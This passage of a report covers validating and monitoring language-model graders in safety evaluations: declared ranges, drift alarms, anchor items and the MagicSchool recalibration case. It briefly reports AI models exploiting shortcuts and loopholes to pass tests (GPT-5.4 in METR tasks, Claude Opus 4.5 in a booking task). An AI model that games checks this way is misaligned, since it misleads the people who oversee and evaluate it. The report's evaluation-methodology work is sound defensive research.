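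Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy on new data can be determined without labels only if assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the distribution of correct labels for every input. For example, suppose all texts are either technical or plain, and a grader flags every technical one. In the old data, half the texts were harmful, and the grader flagged 90% of the harmful texts and 30% of the harmless ones, or 60% overall. It now flags 36% of a new batch.

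| What changed | Harmful texts in the new batch | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm became rarer, but harmful and harmless texts look as before | 10% | 72% |
| Technical texts became rarer, but each kind is harmful as often as before | 35% | 83% |

The unlabelled batch is identical in the two cases, so no analysis of it could show which is true. People could tell the cases apart by labelling a few dozen texts, which is why spot checks remain necessary even with good detectors.

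### Can models report their own limits?

A simpler idea is to ask the grader whether it can judge an input. Feng and colleagues tried a version of this by asking a model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Used alone, the answer caught 7% of failures on average across the seven unfamiliar kinds. Adding it to the classifier's score raised the average from 31% to 34%, and the combination flagged only 1.1% of the harmless Swahili conversations. In this trial, self-reports were therefore somewhat useful, but less so than perplexity or distance.

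*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) studied the related question of whether models can tell which rules need a judge. A program can check whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure was "adequate". Rhodes had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) sort 832 conditions from six collections of rules and tasks into these two types.

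Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) was 0.92–0.99 on clear cases, but fell to 0.20–0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. The models erred in different directions on those 231 conditions, so when all four called a condition checkable by code, they were right 97% of the time. On 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent, the models made the same mistakes, and that figure fell to 83%. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulatory conditions, where it wrongly called 1% of the conditions that require judgment checkable by code. It was the least cautious on the agent's rules, where it did so for 71%.

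One of the agent's rules forbids it to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. The rule names a data field, but the agent fills in that field itself, so a program that reads only the field can't tell whether the customer explicitly consented.

A model could be bad at sorting rules by type but better at assessing whether its verdict on a particular reply is reliable. Models also supplied most of the reference answers for the regulations, so the 97% partly measures agreement with another model. The kappa figures don't depend on those answers, and they were similarly low (0.34–0.48) on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted without seeing the models' labels. The four models are no longer recent, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later left judgment calls to code more often than any of them, doing so for 41% of those in the regulations and 92% of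 those in the agent's rules.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but didn't make them reliable. Where the new instructions turned disagreement into consensus, the consensus was right 58% of the time, while always answering "code" would have been right 75%. In a small test with 20 conditions, Rhodes also repeated one step of the models' work five times, but the stability of the results didn't distinguish the two types of condition. A grader may still be wrong about its limits even if it gives the same confident answer about them every time.

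## Who enforces the range, and what happens when it is exceeded?

Declaring a range has no effect unless someone withholds or flags the verdicts that fall outside it. That job currently falls to the team running the evaluation, because official guidance doesn't assign it to anyone else. Both a detector and the grader itself can miss failures, so enforcement requires software and a steady supply of human labels.

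### A check inside the evaluation pipeline

An evaluation pipeline is the software that sends a model's replies to the grader and collects the verdicts. It can enforce a range in five steps:

1. The program reads the declaration from a file in which each limit is a separate entry, such as a maximum of 600 words, with a note of whether software or a person checks it.
2. It confirms that the grader's version, prompt and sampling settings are the declared ones. If any of them differs, it stops, because every verdict would come from an untested grader.
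3. It compares the planned use of the verdicts with the permitted decisions.
4. It compares each reply with the limits, and measures how far the reply is from those in the validation study.
5. It gives each reply one of three outcomes, and reports how many replies received each.

A reply that meets every entry in the declaration gets an ordinary score. If the declaration doesn't settle whether the reply is in range, or the reply is unusually far from the validated ones, its score is marked "unvalidated". A reply that the declaration excludes gets no score, not even one with a warning attached, because people tend to copy a number without its warning, as happened with GPT-judge's accuracy figures.

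Suppose model B gave 2,000 replies to plain requests about fraud and cyberattacks, and a safety team wants to choose some of them for human review. The team runs the replies through this check with Grader H.

| Outcome | Replies | Reason | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,500 | Meet every entry | 200 |
| Score marked unvalidated | 300 | 220 mix prose with a few lines of code; 80 are unusually far from the validation replies | 75 |
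| No score | 200 | 130 are in Korean; 70 have more than 600 words | None graded |

The 80 unusual replies are no cause for concern yet, because a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 79 of the 1,580 replies that meet the written limits even if nothing had changed. Reviewers read the 275 flagged replies, the 200 unscored ones, and a random sample of the replies that Grader H passed. The sample is partly meant to find entries that software can't check, such as stories.

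The team might also want to publish a rate of harm for model B, based on the share of its replies that Grader H flagged. The program should block this, because the declaration doesn't permit estimates of how often a model causes harm. Anyone can bypass such a check by calling the grader directly, so it mainly prevents accidental reuse that nobody notices. If the program records every override and the name of whoever made it, readers can at least see the deliberate cases.

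### Spot checks and anchor items

To catch wrong verdicts on replies that pass every check, people need to keep labelling a small random sample of recent replies without seeing the grader's verdicts.

Anchor items reveal a different problem, a change in the grader itself. Their inputs and correct verdicts stay the same, so if the grader's verdicts on them change, the grader must have changed. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. A supplier upgraded the model behind a grader for factual accuracy, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The products had not become worse, but the team spent a good deal of time confirming this. A daily run of anchor items would probably have pointed to the grader within minutes.

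Grader H's declaration requires a new check if the verdicts on more than 2 of its 100 anchor items change. If an update changes 5% of verdicts on such items, this rule detects it 88% of the time. Anchor items never change, so they can't reveal a shift in the traffic. Easy items may also keep their verdicts when an update changes those on borderline replies, so a useful set includes some borderline items on which the grader's verdicts are stable from run to run.

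### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every new label causes false alarms, just as repeating a batch test every day does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show this with a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. A standard 90% lower bound was wrong about 10% of the time when they checked it once, but far more often when they did so after every observation. Correcting for each check separately made the test too insensitive.

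They instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. Let $U_S$ be an upper bound on the error rate in the original validation data, $L_t$ a lower bound on the average error rate over the first $t$ new labels, and $\epsilon$ the increase that the user will tolerate. The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_S + \epsilon$$

If the true increase never exceeds $\epsilon$, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, however often the team checks. The method requires true labels, which may arrive late, but it ignores harmless shifts. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways, only one distortion consistently harmed the classifier enough to trigger the alarm.

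The team can also set a fixed limit on how often people disagree with the grader, and test it with the same kind of betting as in a conformal test martingale. Suppose Grader H may disagree with people on at most 10% of its verdicts, and the team wants to detect a rise to 19%, as in the earlier example where news reports became common. Each disagreement multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.19/0.10, or 1.9, and each agreement by 0.81/0.90, or 0.9. If the true rate stays at or below 10%, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate is 19% from the start, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 80 labels, or about four weeks at 20 labels a week.

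Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Even with the best bet for a rise to 12%, the team would need about 1,400 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise reports that the expected delay shrinks as the harm from a shift grows, which is convenient for safety monitoring.

Adding labels from a second grader can slightly shorten the wait for an alarm. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use prediction-powered inference to combine 15 machine-made labels with each true one. In a test on a question-answering model, the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for true labels alone. With a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450, still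 some 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

None of these methods replaces a deliberate search for harmful examples when harm is rare. If 2% of replies are harmful, labeling 20 random replies a week will turn up only one harmful reply every two or three weeks on average.

### Events that call for a new check

A team will know about some changes in advance, so it needn't wait for an alarm. The table lists the main ones and a sensible first response to each.

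| Event | What may have changed | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New judged model | The grader's error rates on that model's replies | Label a random sample of its replies, and look for harmful ones deliberately |
| New wording of the rubric | How the grader reads the same policy | Rerun the grader on the old labelled replies |
| New harm policy | The correct labels | Relabel the old replies, then rerun the grader |
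| Provider update to the grader | Verdicts on the same text | Run the anchor items, then all the old labelled replies |
| Drift alarm | The mix of inputs or the grader's accuracy | Label recent replies, including the unusual ones |

Even a carefully written check can give the wrong result when it is applied to a new model. Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the booking policy. The test counted this as a failure, although the solution was better for the customer than the one the test's developers had expected.

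After any of these events, the pipeline should mark new scores as unvalidated until the grader passes the check. A drift alarm also casts doubt on older scores, because the change came before the alarm. The team should mark all scores since the last successful check as unvalidated too, and rescore them if the grader turns out to be at fault. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives a good example from METR, an independent evaluator, which reported enlarging its set of tasks and moving to new software, and re-evaluated models under the new setup.

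### Twenty-one graders at MagicSchool

MagicSchool offers a rare account of a company recalibrating graders already in use. Its graders run after the fact and send suspicious outputs to analysts, while a separate system moderates students' conversations in real time. Each grader looks for one kind of failure, such as a mishandled student crisis, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off.

Over six months, the graders recorded about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model confirmed only 6% of those failures. The team then ran most graders up to five times on each item and counted a failure only if every run agreed. It also chose the underlying model separately for each grader and softened many of the rubrics, for instance by telling the grader to pass anything that was a judgment call.

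| On 2,482 synthetic test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

An analyst would previously have read 167 flags to find one real failure, and now reads about two. The improvement is too large to be a measurement artifact, but the exact figures are uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues checked the earlier flags with a mixture of fixed rules and human judgment, and the later ones entirely by hand. They also chose the final settings using the same test cases, so the graders may do worse on new ones. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or truncated replies, so the overall precision provides little evidence about the student-safety graders.

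Making graders more lenient could have caused them to miss serious harm. The team therefore built a set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each grader, and people confirmed that each was unambiguous. After the changes, all 21 graders caught all their cases, whereas the weakest had previously caught 73%. Five other graders, which check whether a model followed all its instructions, still raised too many flags, and the team did not deploy their new versions.

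The severe set is a good safeguard against softening a rubric too far, but it can't measure a grader's sensitivity in use. Even on cases of exactly this kind, catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, and catching 79 out of 79 is compatible with a rate as low as 95.4%. The team also discarded borderline cases when it built the set. It rejected settings for the most critical graders unless they caught every case, so those graders' perfect results are not independent findings. Some of the models that wrote the cases also serve as graders, which may have made the cases easier to recognise.

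The missing borderline cases matter because requiring unanimous runs can reduce detection of subtle failures much more than detection of blatant ones. Suppose one run catches a blatant failure 99.9% of the time and a subtler one 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, three unanimous runs catch the blatant failure 99.7% of the time but the subtler one only 51%. The detection rate on the severe set would therefore hardly change. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that this set doesn't cover moderate cases and that their rule would be unsuitable for live moderation. They record the items on which the runs disagreed, and labelling a sample of these would be a good way to look for missed harm.

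### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted advice on automated testing, under the name NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the initial public draft appeared on January 30, 2026, its practices are voluntary, and the comment period ended on March 31. NIST's page still presents it as a draft. In November, NIST opened comments on another draft with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns how much AI helps people carry out tasks. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

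The most specific official advice on graders is in *Best Practice*, a document for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the network's first such document. *Best Practice* recommends checking a language-model grader against human judgments on a representative sample, using the same graders and rubrics for every model in a comparison, and keeping the grader's logs along with model versions and settings.

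However, this guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents and tests of how models tend to behave, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. A grader that counts successful jailbreaks is therefore outside its scope, though its advice on human validation would be just as useful there.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a declaration. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. A declaration would help a company demonstrate all three,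 but none of them requires the company to publish a grader's range.

### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written to accompany a $5 million grant programme, advises researchers to calibrate graders against expert labels, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts. It lists a model grading itself or related models as a common flaw. Anthropic's own ExploitGym test has this flaw because the judge is always the model under evaluation, though people did check the judge's verdicts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that in safety tests before a release, Claude models likewise grade the replies and people review them as an additional check.

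OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state what claim a test supports, which system they tested and how they looked for errors, including unfair scoring. In an example from its playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some apparent successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and removing these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

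According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends checking the grader by scoring the same output several times, comparing the grader with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and running at least two models. Google suggests that disagreement between models can reveal a deteriorating grader without immediate human review. Disagreement is a reasonable warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that the graders are working properly, because the graders in the "Coin Flip" audit often made the same mistakes.

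None of these recommendations includes a declared range for graders. The international guidance comes closest, with its recommendation that evaluators define what they are measuring, specify the scope and acknowledge what they leave out. But that information describes the whole test, so a reader still could not tell whether its grader had ever judged a reply in Korean. Developers who publish a range therefore do so voluntarily, and anyone who wants to rely on the grader, such as a customer or a benchmark's organiser, would have to insist on one.

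### Cost and delay

The most obvious objection is that labeling takes too long. Testing 120 cells separately for misses and false alarms takes at least 14,160 labels, or about 700 hours of work at three minutes each, and experts may need longer. Few teams would do this much labeling, and most don't have to. A range of 12 cells needs about 70 hours by the same calculation, and 20 spot checks a week add about 50 hours a year. Finding enough harmful replies takes additional time.

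Skipping the labels also creates work. At three minutes each, reading MagicSchool's original 4,002 flags would take 200 hours and uncover 24 real failures. If a team lacks the resources to validate a grader for a broad claim, it can make a narrower claim, or have people label a random sample and estimate the rate of harm directly.

Checks can also slow down releases, since each new model needs fresh labels. This delay is a serious problem when the new model is safer than the one it would replace. But one person can label a first sample of 200 replies in about 10 hours, and several people can share the work while other tests continue. In the meantime, the team can use unvalidated scores to look for problems, and only has to delay decisions that depend on the grader being right, such as whether to claim that the new model is safer. Measuring sensitivity may take longer, and that delay is harder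 to avoid.

### Incentives to declare too much

A wider range makes a grader more attractive to users, so its developer has a reason to exaggerate it. Users may not object, because a wide range spares them the work of checking. Requiring labelled evidence for every cell helps, but a dishonest or careless developer could still choose easy examples.

Outside audits are a stronger remedy and needn't cover every declared cell. If 3 of 12 declared cells are unreliable, an auditor who tests 5 at random has an 84% chance of including at least one of the 3. If the grader's error rate in an unreliable cell is 15% instead of the declared 5%, an auditor who checks it against 59 fresh labels will almost certainly find errors, about 9 on average. It is harder to find an auditor who has access to the grader and a reason to publish bad results.

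### Hard cases that disappear from the score

Like abstention, withholding verdicts on out-of-range replies can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the team in the earlier example has people label a random sample of the replies that received each outcome, to estimate model B's rate of harm without relying on Grader H.

| Outcome | Replies | Labelled | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful replies |
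|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,500 | 150 | 12 (8%) | 120 |
| Score marked unvalidated | 300 | 60 | 12 (20%) | 60 |
| No score | 200 | 50 | 15 (30%) | 60 |
| All | 2,000 | 260 | | 240 (12%) |

A report that covered only the in-range replies would put the rate of harm at 8%, but the best estimate for the whole batch is 12%, give or take about 4 points. A developer could exploit this gap if a model's harmful replies usually exceed 600 words, because Grader H would not score most of them.

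Labelling a sample of the unscored replies, as the team did here, answers the objection better than grading everything, which would add only the least reliable verdicts. If nobody can label a sample, the report should give the full range of possible overall harmful rates. In this batch, anywhere from 0 to 200 of the 200 unscored replies could be harmful, so that range is 10 percentage points wide. If one of two models being compared has many more unscored replies than the other, the pipeline should withhold the comparison until people have labelled samples from all three groups for both models.
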